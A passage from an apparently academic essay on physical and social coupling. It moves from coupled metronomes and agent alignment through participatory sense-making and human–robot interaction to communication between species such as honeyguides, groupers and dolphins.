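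The tortoises' encounter also differs from a horse and rider's years together in that it doesn't change the rules by which they respond to light. The responses of a robot in an experiment by Dautenhahn did change. Ogden, Dautenhahn and Stribling describe the experiment as a kind of dance in *Interactional Structure Applied to the Identification and Generation of Visual Interactive Behavior*. The robot cycled through a few basic movements while a person moved a hand left, right, up, down, clockwise or anticlockwise. For every pairing of a hand movement with a robot movement, the robot stored a number, which went up if the pairing occurred in two consecutive time steps and down when it didn't occur. A person who kept circling a hand clockwise whenever the robot turned would gradually strengthen that response.

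Ogden and colleagues define interaction as activity in which each agent's actions influence the other's, and they compare it with structural coupling. The dance does not meet their definition, since the person leads throughout and the robot only responds. They suggest giving the robot goals, such as producing a certain sequence of movements with the person, and a second set of numbers for learning how people respond to its actions. The robot could then steer the dance a little without taking it over.

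### Metronomes on a board

Two systems can fall into step if they affect each other strongly enough. Suppose two metronomes stand side by side on a light board that can roll from side to side. Each swing pushes the board slightly, and the board's movement hurries or delays the other metronome. The board is the environment $e$. If it responds almost at once, its movement at any moment depends only on what the metronomes are doing then, so one can leave $e$ out of the equations and treat the metronomes as if they acted on each other directly.

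Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be how far each metronome is through its cycle, and let $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ be the speeds at which they would run alone. A simple standard model is

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt}=\omega_1+K\sin(\theta_2-\theta_1)\qquad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt}=\omega_2+K\sin(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

where $K$ is the strength of the coupling. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the rate at which the phase difference $\varphi=\theta_1-\theta_2$ changes:

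$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=D-2K\sin\varphi$$

Here $D=\omega_1-\omega_2$ is the difference between their natural speeds. $D$ pulls the metronomes apart, and the coupling pushes back by an amount that depends on how far apart they already are. With $D=0.3$ radians per second, two strengths of coupling give the following rates:

| Phase difference | Rate of change with K = 0.2 | Rate of change with K = 0.1 |
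|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30° | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 49° | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 90° | −0.10 | 0.10 |

With $K=0.2$, the difference stops changing when $\sin\varphi=0.3/0.4=0.75$, which is at about 49°. It grows below 49° and shrinks a little above it, so it returns to 49° after a small knock. (The rate is also zero at about 131°, but any small knock there moves the difference away from 131°, and it settles at 49°.) The two metronomes then run at the same speed, with the naturally faster one slightly ahead. The faster one has slowed by 0.15 radians per second, and the slower one has sped up by the same amount.

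With $K=0.1$, the coupling can offset at most 0.2 of the frequency difference $D=0.3$, so the phase difference keeps growing. But the metronomes still affect each other. The faster one gains a whole cycle on the slower one every 28 seconds, instead of every 21 seconds on separate tables, because the phase difference grows slowly when the coupling nearly cancels $D$. The metronomes change from drifting to locking at $K=D/2$, or 0.15.

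The coupling strength $K$ depends partly on the board. A heavier board moves less, so the same two metronomes might synchronize on a thin plank and drift out of step on a thick one. Screwing the board to the table uncouples them entirely. A board can also couple them with the opposite sign, so that they settle into a pattern where one reaches the left end of its swing at about the time the other reaches the right. Christiaan Huygens saw this in the 1660s in two pendulum clocks hanging from a common support.

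The model does not include the metronomes' internal mechanisms, so a clockwork metronome and an electric one could synchronize if their speeds were close enough and each push had the right kind of effect. This supports the argument from other species in one respect, since very different mechanisms can coordinate through a common environment. But a defender of the argument from difference can accept this, because nobody thinks that metronomes communicate.

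### How much two agents must agree

Agents can agree with each other and still be wrong about the world, just as two metronomes in step can both be too slow for the music. This matters in some tasks but not in others. In *On Representational Alignment among Embodied Agents*, Mastrogiovanni (2026) uses this difference to work out how far the internal representations of two differently built agents have to agree.

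In his example, an object moves at a steady speed towards a place where the agents will hand it over. Agent A represents its distance and speed. Agent B represents only the time left until it arrives. At time 0, A estimates that the object is 6 metres away and moving at 2 metres per second. One second later, B estimates that it has 2 seconds to go. Their representations have no quantity in common, but each can convert its own into a predicted time of arrival:

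$$q_A=0+\frac{6}{2}=3\text{ s}\qquad q_B=1+2=3\text{ s}$$

The agents compare their predictions and find no difference. The object arrives at 4 seconds, but both agents reach for it a second early and miss.

The agents can learn only the difference $q_A-q_B$ from the comparison, and it is zero whether both predict 3 seconds, 4 or 40. The remaining uncertainty is harmless if they only have to act at the same moment, say by each raising an arm, and they then have no reason to remove it, but it does matter if they have to catch the object.

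Mastrogiovanni's general rule is that the comparison is sufficient when

$$\Omega_C(q)\subseteq[q]_\Theta$$

Here $q$ is the actual pair of predictions, and $\Omega_C(q)$ is the set of pairs that would look the same as $q$ when the agents compare their predictions. $[q]_\Theta$ is the set of pairs that would lead to the same task outcome as $q$. The agents can leave any ambiguity unresolved if it can't change the outcome.

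Where the rule fails, the agents need what Mastrogiovanni calls a sensorimotor anchor, which is information they get by sensing or touching their surroundings. Suppose the object passes a post 1.5 seconds before it reaches the hand-off point, and A sees it pass at 2.5 seconds. A can now work out that the object will arrive at 4 seconds, a second later than A predicted. Since B made the same prediction, B was also a second early. A's single observation corrects both agents, provided that B gets the correction in time. This would work even if their predictions had differed. If B had predicted 3.5 seconds, A's error and the half-second difference between the predictions would have shown that B was half a second early.

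Mastrogiovanni also proves a lower limit on how many such measurements the agents need. It equals the number of independent ways their estimates could shift that would affect the task but not show up in the comparison. Raising their arms together requires none, and catching the object requires one. Meeting at a particular spot on a floor would require two if the agents could compare only the offset between their estimates of where it was, because both estimates could be wrong by the same amount along the room or across it.

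The agents can succeed without knowing the exact errors in their predictions. If A learns only that its prediction is within 0.5 seconds of the truth, and B's prediction is within 0.2 seconds of A's, then B's must be within 0.7 seconds of the truth. That may be accurate enough to catch the object.

The paper presents a theorem and two versions of one toy example, with no experiments on robots or people. The analysis assumes two agents, one fixed task and an outcome that is fully determined by the agents' predictions. The limit on the number of measurements holds only for small changes around a given pair of estimates, and a suitable measurement may not exist. In the example, the agents know exactly how long the object takes to get from the post to the hand-off point. With three or more agents, every pair might agree well enough even though the group as a whole does not. A distinction that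 is irrelevant to one task can matter in the next, so a robot that shares a kitchen with someone for years would have to agree with them about much more than a robot that catches a single object.

The result is still a problem for the premise that communication needs a shared experienced world, at least when it serves a practical task. A and B can succeed even though nothing in one agent's representation resembles anything in the other's, and the proof does not depend on whether either of them experiences the object.

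A defender of the argument from difference could reply that Mastrogiovanni takes the hard part for granted, namely that both agents can convert their representations into something comparable. Arrival times can be converted with a line of arithmetic. For a glass of water, the difficulty depends on what the person and the robot are trying to do. If the robot is passing the glass across a table, they may need to compare only a place and a time. If the person asks whether the water tastes stale, it is much harder to say what the robot could convert into an answer.

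## From physical coupling to social coupling

Two clocks on one shelf can synchronize, and so can the steps of two friends walking home. In both cases, a physical link lets each affect the other's timing. The clocks' coupling isn't social, because social coupling requires agents that each adjust to the other as an agent, so that the interaction shapes what both do. The argument from other species needs an account of what the friends have that the clocks lack.

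Closer coordination can't be what makes coupling social, because coordination happens too easily. *Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) defines coordination as a non-accidental match between the behaviour of two systems that is closer than one would expect from what each can do. People walking along a road don't meet this definition, but they may if they are all walking the same way, as on a march. Two garden lamps that come on at dusk also meet it. Coordination can also be hard to prevent. In an experiment by Schmidt and O'Brien, pairs of people swung pendulums by hand and tried not to synchronise. They succeeded while looking away from each other, but once they could look, their swings tended to synchronise.

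### Regulating an encounter

De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition of social interaction can be set out as four conditions:

1. At least two autonomous agents are coupled.
2. They regulate the coupling, and what they are trying to affect is the coupling itself.
3. The encounter acquires an organisation of its own. Patterns of coordination keep the encounter going, and the encounter makes those patterns more likely.
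4. No agent loses its autonomy in the process, although the interaction may widen or narrow what it can do.

People at a crowded bus stop warm one another, so their bodies are coupled, but this isn't a social interaction because nobody is regulating the exchange of heat. If one person edged closer for warmth and her neighbour edged away, they would begin to regulate it. Similarly, bumping into a stranger isn't social at first, but the apologies afterwards are.

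To illustrate how an encounter can have its own organisation, De Jaegher and Di Paolo describe two people who meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Both step to the same side, then both step back, and so on. Each wants to get past, yet their movements keep them face to face. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that at every move, each person independently switches sides with probability $p$. They are still blocked if both switch or neither does:

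$$P(\text{still blocked})=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If $p=0.5$, they are still blocked half the time and need two moves on average to get past. If $p=0.9$, they are still blocked 82 per cent of the time and need between five and six moves on average. So two people who are both very likely to step aside block each other for longer than two people who each decide by tossing a coin.

De Jaegher and Di Paolo conclude that interactions can't in general be reduced to individual behaviour. The calculation suggests that this is true only in a limited sense, since two individual habits and a narrow corridor are enough to produce the deadlock. But neither habit would delay anyone in an empty corridor, and a psychologist who tested each person alone would find that neither aims to stand still.

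Autonomy is the condition that matters most for robots. De Jaegher and Di Paolo call a system autonomous if it consists of processes that depend on one another, together keep the system in existence, and would tend to run down without this organisation. A living cell is the standard example (autopoiesis), but they also allow for autonomy in how an organism moves and senses. A person can therefore lose autonomy in one role and keep it in another. An employee whose boss dismisses her loses that role, but their conversation is still social because she can answer back.

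In ballroom dancing, the follower lets the leader guide her, but she still moves herself and affects how he moves. If she went limp, he would be carrying her around like a doll, and the dance would no longer be a social interaction. De Jaegher and Di Paolo say the same about coercion and torture, which stop being social interactions if they break the victim's autonomy and leave the other person dealing with an object.

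Sense-making is an organism's activity of dealing with its surroundings in terms of what matters to it. A sponge, for instance, is soft to a hand that squeezes it but solid ground to an ant. Sense-making becomes participatory when autonomous agents coordinate this activity, so that their interaction changes what things mean to them or produces meanings that none of them would have reached alone.

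This happens to different degrees. A man looking for his keys may simply follow a friend's pointing finger, and the keys then become significant to him through her. The effect can also be unintended. De Jaegher and Di Paolo use a quoted conversation to show what a delay on a poor video line can do. A woman praises a presentation, and there is a pause. She takes the silence for disagreement and adds that it was good if you're into that kind of work. Her colleague adjusts to this weaker praise and agrees without enthusiasm. The two colleagues end up with a lukewarm opinion that perhaps neither of them held at the start.

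### The partner and the shadow

In everyday encounters, it is hard to separate what the interaction contributes from what each person would have worked out alone. *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions* (Lenay and Stewart, 2012) describes a method that removes almost everything but the interaction. The method grew out of the same research as Lenay's single light sensor on a finger. The user moves a point around a computer screen with one hand. Whenever the point crosses a black pixel, small pins press against a finger of the other hand. The pins are either all up or all down, so the user receives only one bit of information at any moment and has to move back and forth across an object to locate it.

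In *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009) reduced the space to a line and put two people on it who could not see or hear each other. Each could come across three things: the point that represented the partner, a fixed object, and a "shadow" that copied the partner's movements at a constant distance. All three felt the same. The participants had to click whenever they thought they had met the other person.

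The shadow moved like a person because a person was moving it. It differed from the partner only in that it couldn't feel anything. When one participant crossed the other's point, the pins rose for both, but when a participant crossed the shadow, the partner's pins stayed down.

| What a participant touches | Who feels it | What usually happens next | Share of contacts | Share of clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
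| The partner | Both people | Both turn back and meet again | 52% | 66% |
| The partner's shadow | Only the one who touches it | The partner moves on and takes the shadow along | 15% | 23% |
| The fixed object | Only the one who touches it | It is in the same place on the way back | 33% | 11% |

Individual participants could tell moving things from still ones, but showed no sign of telling a person from a shadow. They clicked on the partner almost three times as often as on the shadow, but they also touched the partner more than three times as often. Dividing the share of clicks by the share of contacts gives about 1.3 for the partner, 1.5 for the shadow and 0.3 for the fixed object. Touching the shadow was therefore no less likely to lead to a click than touching the partner, while touching the fixed object was much less likely to.

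The rest of the result came from the interaction itself. People naturally turn back when they feel something, to check what it was. If Ana and Ben cross, both turn back and cross again, and this can keep them together for some time. If Ana crosses Ben's shadow, she turns back, but Ben has felt nothing and carries on, so his shadow soon moves away from her. *Carving Up Participation* (Zebrowski and McGraw, 2022) cites this experiment as evidence for participatory sense-making.

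A good objection to that reading is that turning back after a touch is a simple rule, which a machine can follow. In 2008 Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka gave simulated agents the task, and the agents also ended up spending their time with each other, though nobody supposes that they recognised anyone. The rule separates partners from shadows just as the board brings the metronomes into step. The human participants, unlike the agents, knew another person was on the line, and they clicked when they judged that they had met that person. So the experiment shows that an interaction can make a correct judgement likely, but each person may still form that judgement individually.

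In 2014, Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami tried to get closer to the participants' experience. They asked pairs to cooperate in finding each other, allowed each person one click per trial and then asked how clearly they had been aware of the other's presence. Participants more often clicked correctly, and more often reported the clearest awareness, when both had been regulating the interaction. This correlation fits two explanations. The joint activity might be part of sensing another person's presence, as the researchers argue, or it might only give each participant better evidence of it. Lenay and Stewart themselves say that individuals can later learn to use patterns that first arose between them. For example, a participant can learn to tell a person from a shadow by noticing that some contacts last because the other keeps coming back.

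Infants may respond to the same difference. De Jaegher and Di Paolo describe an experiment by Murray and Trevarthen in which mothers and babies saw each other over a live video link. The babies became upset when the researchers replaced the live picture with a recording of the mother from earlier in the session. Her face was just as expressive, but it no longer responded to the baby. Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments with adults.

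### Two people and a spring

In perceptual crossing, each person can only brush past the other, but other experiments have joined people so that they pull on each other all the time. In one by Reed and colleagues, summarised by Zebrowski and McGraw, participants turned a handle to move a mark onto a target, either alone or with a second person attached to the same mechanism. Pairs were faster, although the partners spent much of their effort pushing against each other and many felt that the other person was in the way. Zebrowski and McGraw add that the participants didn't know which condition they were in, which is hard to reconcile with complaints about a partner. If they didn't know that anyone else was there, they can't have been knowingly cooperating.

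In a 2014 experiment by Ganesh and colleagues, two people each used one hand to follow a moving target while motors connected their hands as if by an elastic band. The researchers did not tell them about the link. Both partners improved, including the better one, but only when linked to a partner who reacted. The improvement remained after the researchers removed the link.

It isn't obvious why a good tracker should benefit from being tied to a poor one. Suppose that Ana's estimates of the target's position are typically off by 1 centimetre and Ben's by 2, and that their errors are independent. If the spring simply pulled both hands to the midpoint, the typical error would be

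$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2+2^2}{4}}\approx 1.1\text{ cm}$$

This helps Ben but makes Ana slightly worse. She does better if she treats the pull as information about where Ben thinks the target is, and gives his estimate less weight because he is less accurate. The best weights are 4/5 for her own estimate and 1/5 for his, which gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{1^2\times 2^2}{1^2+2^2}}\approx 0.9\text{ cm}$$

Ben can reach the same figure by using the same weights, so his error falls by more than half and hers by about a tenth. These reductions are upper limits because a real spring transmits the partner's estimate imperfectly.

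In 2017 Takagi and colleagues proposed that people do something like this without realising it. A partner's hand always lags a little behind the target, so its position alone is a poor guide to the target. In their model, each person works out from the forces where the partner is trying to go and combines that goal with their own estimate. The model explained people's movements better than rival models. The researchers then built it into a robot, and people linked to the robot improved as much as people linked to another person.

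In the model, each partner adjusts to the other's goal, which a pair of metronomes can't do because neither has one. Functionally, this looks like adjusting to the other as an agent, even though Ganesh's participants didn't know there was an agent to adjust to. The robot's success may mean that robots can be coupled to people socially, or that the improvement in tracking was never a sign of social coupling. The tracking scores would be the same in either case, so they aren't evidence for one over the other.

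### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

People who say that social interaction rests on physical coupling may mean that physical coupling is enough to make an interaction social, that it makes social coupling easier, or that social coupling is impossible without it.

Physical coupling isn't enough for social coupling, as the clocks, the crowd at the bus stop and Walter's circling tortoises show. In the experiment on the line, the shadow copied a real person's movements, but touching it led to no lasting interaction because the influence ran only one way.

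The experiments support the claim that physical coupling can make social coupling easier. When both people could feel the contact, it kept them together on the line, and an elastic link improved tracking without anyone having to talk or plan. How much coupling helps depends on its kind. In the corridor, two people's movements get in the way of what both want, and in Reed's experiment the partners wasted effort by pulling in opposite directions. Stronger coordination isn't always more pleasant. De Jaegher and Di Paolo cite research in which moderate coordination went with the warmest feelings, and they point out that two people can be well coordinated in a furious argument.

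None of these experiments can show that physical coupling is necessary, because the participants had it in all of them. A text conversation between two people on different continents is a better test, because they can't touch, see or hear each other. *Enactive Intersubjectivity* lists bodily resonance, the matching of feelings, and coordinated gestures and expressions of face and voice among the components of an interaction, and a text conversation lacks most of these.

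Yet it can meet De Jaegher and Di Paolo's conditions. Each person decides when to answer, changes the subject, asks whether something is wrong after a long silence, and remains free to stop. If physical coupling means two bodies responding to each other from moment to moment, social coupling doesn't require it.

The two people are still physically coupled in the broader sense, which includes any influence through light, sound or changes in the surroundings. When one presses keys, a signal makes letters appear on the other's screen. Two agents can adjust to each other only if each can affect the other, so it follows without any experiment that physical coupling in this sense is necessary.

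Everyone who sends text messages first learned to communicate with people they could see, hear or touch. *From participatory sense-making to language* (Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher, 2014) treats language use as a form of social sense-making, so on this view a text conversation may depend on skills that began in bodily encounters. That could be true of humans but not of every possible agent.

### Robots and the autonomy condition

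No interaction with an existing robot seems to meet the definition of social interaction, because no existing robot is autonomous in the required sense. By this definition, a person who talks to such a robot is using a complicated tool. A robot that works without supervision is autonomous in the engineering sense, but its processes don't keep one another in existence. De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher wrote in 2010 that interactions with robots could be social if the robots were autonomous in their sense, and Zebrowski and McGraw concede that none is yet.

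This result is a problem because it doesn't depend on anything that happens in the interaction. Suppose Ben leaves the experiment on the line and a program takes over his point, turning back at each touch just as he did. Ana's movements, her sensations and the pattern between them could all stay the same, but the interaction would no longer be social. De Jaegher and Di Paolo can reply that nothing was at stake for the program. But then the difference lies in what kind of thing each participant is, and their theory was supposed to shift attention from individuals to what happens between them.

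In 2003, Di Paolo suggested a way to relax the condition. Instead of metabolism, a robot might have habits, meaning self-sustaining patterns of activity that the robot acts to preserve. Such a robot would have a way of life without being alive. Whether anything would matter to it is the same dispute as the one over Fuchs's view of feeling.

### Perceiving what a robot can do

Another response drops the requirement that the two participants be alike. The philosopher Johanna Seibt and her colleagues object to the usual assumption that people who treat robots socially must be imagining human abilities in them. They introduced the term "sociomorphing" for perceiving social capacities that a non-human thing really has. Zebrowski and McGraw report five characteristics of sociomorphing. It is direct perception, it usually happens without conscious thought, and it arises in practical interaction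 and guides it. The capacities perceived are non-human, though they may resemble human ones closely or hardly at all, and an outside observer would also find the features the person perceives.

People do this with animals. Someone may undress in front of a dog without embarrassment and still expect it to come when called. Zebrowski's dog steals things and carries them into view so that someone will chase it. She wants the object back while the dog wants to run, and the game lasts longer the angrier she gets. The two have very different capacities, but each is plainly responding to the other.

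Zebrowski and McGraw want to combine this idea with participatory sense-making, so that researchers can describe degrees of sociality between people and machines. One of their examples is Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Some Japanese families held funerals for Aibos that could no longer be repaired. One owner said getting an Aibo was like having a new baby because the family had to raise it. Zebrowski and McGraw argue that the owners were responding to Aibo's own capacities, not mistaking it for a dog or a child.

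It is difficult to decide which perceptions are correct. When the sociologist Sherry Turkle visited Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, its head turned to follow her. She was embarrassed to notice that this made her happy, and she found herself competing with another visitor for its attention. Cog could track a moving person, but critics dispute whether it could pay attention to someone in the sense that would make competing for its attention reasonable. Seibt's definition counts Turkle's reaction as sociomorphing only if Cog really had that capacity, so one needs some other way to find out whether it did. The framework also can't fulfill Zebrowski and McGraw's hope of making autonomy a matter of degree, because a change in how people experience a robot doesn't change how the robot maintains itself.

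### Affective coordination

Turkle thinks that robots which appear to care about people deceive them. She writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love". Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, answer that she relies on a mistaken picture of emotion, inherited from Descartes. In that picture, emotions are private inner events, and a facial expression is true or false depending on whether it matches the emotion inside.

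Damiano and Dumouchel propose that emotions are a way for agents to coordinate. If a woman frowns at her brother's suggestion, he becomes hesitant and she softens. Each has changed what the other is disposed to do, without first having to infer a hidden state. Roboticists build something similar in what they call an affective loop, where the robot's expression provokes a feeling in the person, and the person's response changes the robot's next expression. Damiano and Dumouchel say that this doesn't require the person to hold false beliefs about the robot. A man who lends you a jigsaw and warns that it is temperamental is telling you how to handle it, and doesn't think that it has moods.

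This is a good account of how expressions work between people, but it doesn't remove the asymmetry that worries Turkle. Damiano and Dumouchel themselves describe the loop as producing feelings in the person and expressions in the robot. Siblings change how each other feels, whereas a robot's owner changes only what the robot displays and does next. Damiano and Dumouchel grant that the relationship is limited, though they call it genuine. One can agree that the coordination is real and still think a lonely person who believes the robot is fond of them is wrong about something important.

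They also cite mirror neurons as support for direct emotional influence. These brain cells respond both when a person does something and when that person sees someone else do it. De Jaegher and Di Paolo caution that such cells could respond in the same way during smooth and clumsy stretches of an interaction, so their activity can't explain the difference between the two.

### A self that arises between human and robot

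Tanaka (2026), in *Aidification of the self*, gives the most weight to the relationship itself. *Aida* is a Japanese word for the gap between two things, including the rapport between two people. Tanaka argues that awareness of oneself as an object, the "me" that one can think about, arises in this gap. Infants first share attention to objects with a caregiver at about nine months. They come to see their hands as things that others can see too, and by about two they recognise the face in the mirror as the one other people see. On this account, present robots may lack a "me" because they have never learned to see themselves as others see them, and adding sensors would not give them one.

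Tanaka gives three conditions for an interaction to take place within this shared space:

- The participants' words refer to something in the situation that both can get at, often with the help of gaze or gesture.
- Each adjusts to the other in real time.
- The exchange can change what things mean, and doesn't just retrieve meanings that were fixed beforehand.

Tanaka applies them to a video of Ameca, a humanoid robot that speaks through a large language model. Ameca talks fluently about its happiest and saddest days. Then the interviewer tells it that it stinks. It freezes briefly and says the remark is inappropriate, but it doesn't check its body, as a person might by sniffing a sleeve. When the interviewer explains that he was only testing its facial expressions, Ameca says it isn't sure what he means. Tanaka concludes that, for Ameca, "you" didn't refer to its body.

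Tanaka presents this as an illustration, and it is only one video. The pause may have just been processing time. A few lines of code could also make Ameca sniff its sleeve after an insult, and most people still wouldn't credit it with a self, so the missing gesture isn't strong evidence that it lacks one.

Tanaka discusses a more serious objection from the phenomenologist Dan Zahavi. To think about myself as an object, I must already have some basic awareness of my experiences as mine. If a robot has no such awareness, seeing itself through a person's eyes can't supply it, because there would be nobody to do the seeing. Tanaka replies that basic and reflective selfhood develop together through interaction, and that neither exists complete inside an isolated agent. That is plausible for a baby, who can feel hunger and warmth before it can recognise a face in a mirror. A robot might learn from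 people's reactions to predict how it looks to them and to correct itself when a conversation goes wrong. But it could do both without feeling anything, so Tanaka would still have to explain how the relationship turns this ability into a self that the robot experiences.

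## Communication between species

Konrad Lorenz's jackdaw is weak evidence that different species can communicate. Lorenz had raised the bird by hand, so when it called to him for food, it may only have been treating him as a parent and using an ordinary jackdaw call. It is harder to explain wild animals that seek out another species and get help from it in this way. Whether these animals are communicating depends partly on how communication is defined.

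### Signals, cues and eavesdroppers

In *Animal Signals* (2003), the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper define a signal as an act or structure that changes the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of this effect, and that works because the receiver's response has also evolved. Biologists who study learned behaviour also count an act as a signal if the animal learned it because of its effect. On this definition, two animals communicate when one responds to the other's signal, even if neither knows what the other experiences.

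A cue also gives an animal information, but it didn't arise for that purpose. Von Uexküll's tick finds a mammal by the smell of butyric acid from its skin glands, but those glands did not evolve to attract ticks, and the mammal would be better off if ticks couldn't smell the acid. An eavesdropper, by contrast, uses a signal that evolved for its effect on another animal. A male túngara frog calls to attract females, and the fringe-lipped bat follows the call and eats him.

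Some of what looks like communication between species is eavesdropping. Many birds flee when they hear another species' alarm call. In a 2015 experiment in Australia, Robert Magrath and colleagues tested whether wild superb fairy-wrens could learn to do this. At first, the birds did not flee from unfamiliar sounds. After the researchers repeatedly played those sounds while throwing a model hawk overhead, the birds usually fled from the sounds alone. In a later experiment, fairy-wrens learned to flee from a new sound without seeing a hawk, after hearing it together with alarm calls they already knew. A fairy-wren can use another bird's alarm because the same hawk may eat either of them. But the caller may gain nothing from the wren's escape, and might have called in the same way with no wren nearby.

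The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, exploits other species that listen to its alarm calls. When a drongo sees a predator it gives an alarm call, and meerkats that hear it run for cover. Tom Flower and colleagues found that drongos in the Kalahari also give alarm calls when there is no predator but a meerkat has just caught food. The meerkat drops the food and runs, and the drongo takes it. If a false alarm stops working, the drongo often switches to a different call, which may imitate another species' call. The drongo therefore directs these false alarms at another species, but only the drongo benefits from them.

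### Honeyguides and honey-hunters

People and the greater honeyguide, a small brown African bird that eats beeswax, signal to each other and both benefit. The bird knows where wild bees nest, but the nests are often in crevices high up in trees, and the bees sting. A person can calm the bees with smoke and cut the nest open. The bird approaches people with a chattering call and then flies from tree to tree towards a nest. The people take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) mentions a Portuguese missionary who described the partnership in 1588 in what is now Mozambique.

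Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique also call to honeyguides, using a loud trill followed by a grunt, "brrr-hm", which they learn from their fathers or other elders. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg (2016), in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism*, tested whether the birds respond to this call in particular or to any sign of people. On experimental honey-hunting walks, they played recordings of the call, of honey-hunters shouting arbitrary words, or of another bird species. With the Yao call, the chance that a honeyguide would guide them increased from about 33 to 66 per cent, and the overall chance that it would lead them to a bees' nest increased from 17 to 54 per cent.

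The first increase only partly explains the second. When a bird guided the party, the walk led to a nest about half the time with the other sounds (17 divided by 33), but about four-fifths of the time with the Yao call (54 divided by 66). The call therefore seems to keep a bird guiding as well as attract it, and honey-hunters do keep calling while they follow.

Honeyguides might be born with a preference for trills and grunts. Spottiswoode and Wood (2023) tested this in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* by comparing two places where people use different calls. The Hadza of northern Tanzania attract honeyguides with a melodic whistle. The researchers played Hadza whistles, Yao calls and recordings of honey-hunters shouting their own names on 75 half-hour walks in Tanzania and 77 quarter-hour walks in Mozambique. The walks in Tanzania were longer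 because honeyguides are scarcer there. The table gives the percentage of walks on which a honeyguide began to guide.

| Sound | Hadza area, Tanzania | Yao area, Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24% | 73.1% |
| Honey-hunter's name | 26.1% | 50% |

Honeyguides seem to learn the local call. If they had an inborn liking for both calls, both should have worked well in both places, but they did not. The researchers also tested whether each call carried further in its own landscape, and found that the calls faded at about the same rate in the foreign landscape as in the local one. The guiding itself seems to be inborn, since young honeyguides try to guide people within weeks of leaving the nest, and honeyguides do so even where people rarely follow.

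The evidence for learning is indirect, because nobody in these experiments watched a young bird learn a call. The two populations could differ genetically, but Spottiswoode and Wood think this is unlikely because greater honeyguides across Africa show no obvious genetic divergence.

It pays a honey-hunter to use the local call. From earlier fieldwork, Spottiswoode and Wood took it that a Hadza man finds 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide's help and 0.5 without it. For a man who whistles, the expected rate is

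$$0.81\times 3.3+0.19\times 0.5\approx 2.8\text{ nests an hour}$$

If he used the Yao call, the chance of being guided would fall to 0.24 and the expected rate to about 1.2. A bird that ignored the local call would also miss the people most likely to open a nest. So once a call is established in a place, neither people nor birds gain by abandoning it, just as no driver gains by switching to the other side of the road.

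The University of Cape Town's *New paper on human-honeyguide cooperation and communication* (2023) concludes that communication between people and another species can give arbitrary sounds a meaning, much as human language does. The calls do resemble words in relying on convention, but they may not be wholly arbitrary. Hadza men told the researchers that they whistle partly to sound like birds, which may help because they hunt game on the same trips. The Yao do not hunt mammals while looking for honey, and their loud human calls may warn off elephants and lions. To the honeyguide, the call may mean only that someone nearby is likely to open a nest.

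### Groupers, moray eels and octopuses

Honeyguides and people are both warm-blooded and communicate mostly by sound. The fish in *Interspecific Communicative and Coordinated Hunting between Groupers and Giant Moray Eels* differ much more from people, and in some ways from each other. Bshary, Hohner and colleagues (2006) followed 14 groupers in the Red Sea for about 400 hours. Groupers hunt by day in open water, and their prey escape by hiding in the coral. Giant morays usually hunt at night by slipping through crevices, and their prey escape into open water. When the two hunt together, neither the coral nor the open water is safe for the prey.

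A grouper starts a hunt by swimming up to a resting moray and shaking its head three to six times a second, a few centimetres from the moray's face. The two then hunted together on 70 of the 120 occasions when the grouper shook its head (58 per cent), and on 11 of the 38 when it visited without shaking its head (29 per cent). Six groupers that had just eaten a fish did not signal to a moray in the next two hours, although all six did on other days.

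Groupers caught 0.19 prey an hour with a moray and 0.04 without one. Morays caught 0.36 an hour while moving with groupers. Morays alone by day caught nothing, but they were resting rather than hunting. These rates are based on few catches, and groupers made only six with a moray and ten without. The evidence that head-shaking causes the moray to follow is also weaker than the evidence about honeyguide calls, because the groupers, not the researchers, decided when to signal. A grouper that shakes its head may also be hungrier and more persistent in other ways.

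On 21 occasions when prey had already escaped into a crevice, a grouper stayed above it, stood on its head and shook its head, this time with pauses between the shakes. A moray came and searched the crevices on ten of these occasions. A Napoleon wrasse, whose jaws are strong enough to break open hiding places, came on another ten.

In 2013 Vail, Manica and Bshary argued that the grouper's headstand is a referential gesture, a movement that directs another animal's attention to an object. They also observed coral trout, relatives of the grouper, using it with octopuses. Worsley and O'Hara (2018), in *Cross-species referential signalling events in domestic dogs*, describe such gestures as mechanically ineffective, meaning that they achieve nothing by force. A headstand, for example, doesn't push the prey out of its hole. The animal repeats and elaborates the gesture until the recipient responds.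 *Iconicity as Multimodal, Polysemiotic, and Plurifunctional* agrees with Vail and his colleagues that the fish's gestures have the hallmarks of intention.

Bshary and colleagues had offered a simpler explanation for the head-shaking. A moray that has often found food after seeing a grouper shake its head could learn to follow, as a dog learns that the sound of a tin opening comes before dinner. This would still be communication by Maynard Smith and Harper's definition, provided groupers evolved or learned the movement because of its effect on morays. The moray would not need to understand that the grouper wants to show it something.

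Octopuses and fish also influence each other's movements while they hunt. According to *Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, goatfish search the reef for places where prey may be hiding, while the octopus mostly decides which places to try. The study describes the fish as an "extended sensorial system" for the octopus because they search a wider area faster than it could alone. The animals coordinate and divide the work, but a goatfish that leads an octopus somewhere may only be looking for food. To show that its movements are signals, researchers would need evidence that the fish moves differently because of how the octopus will respond.

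### Dolphins and dogs

In southern Brazil, fishers stand on the shore with casting nets and wait for wild bottlenose dolphins to drive migrating mullet towards them. The water is too murky for the fishers to see the shoal. *Synchronous human–dolphin foraging increases fishing success despite prey unpredictability* describes how a dolphin's sudden arching dive, or slap of the head or tail, indicates where the mullet are. The fishers then cast their nets, which break up the shoal and make individual fish easier for the dolphins to catch.

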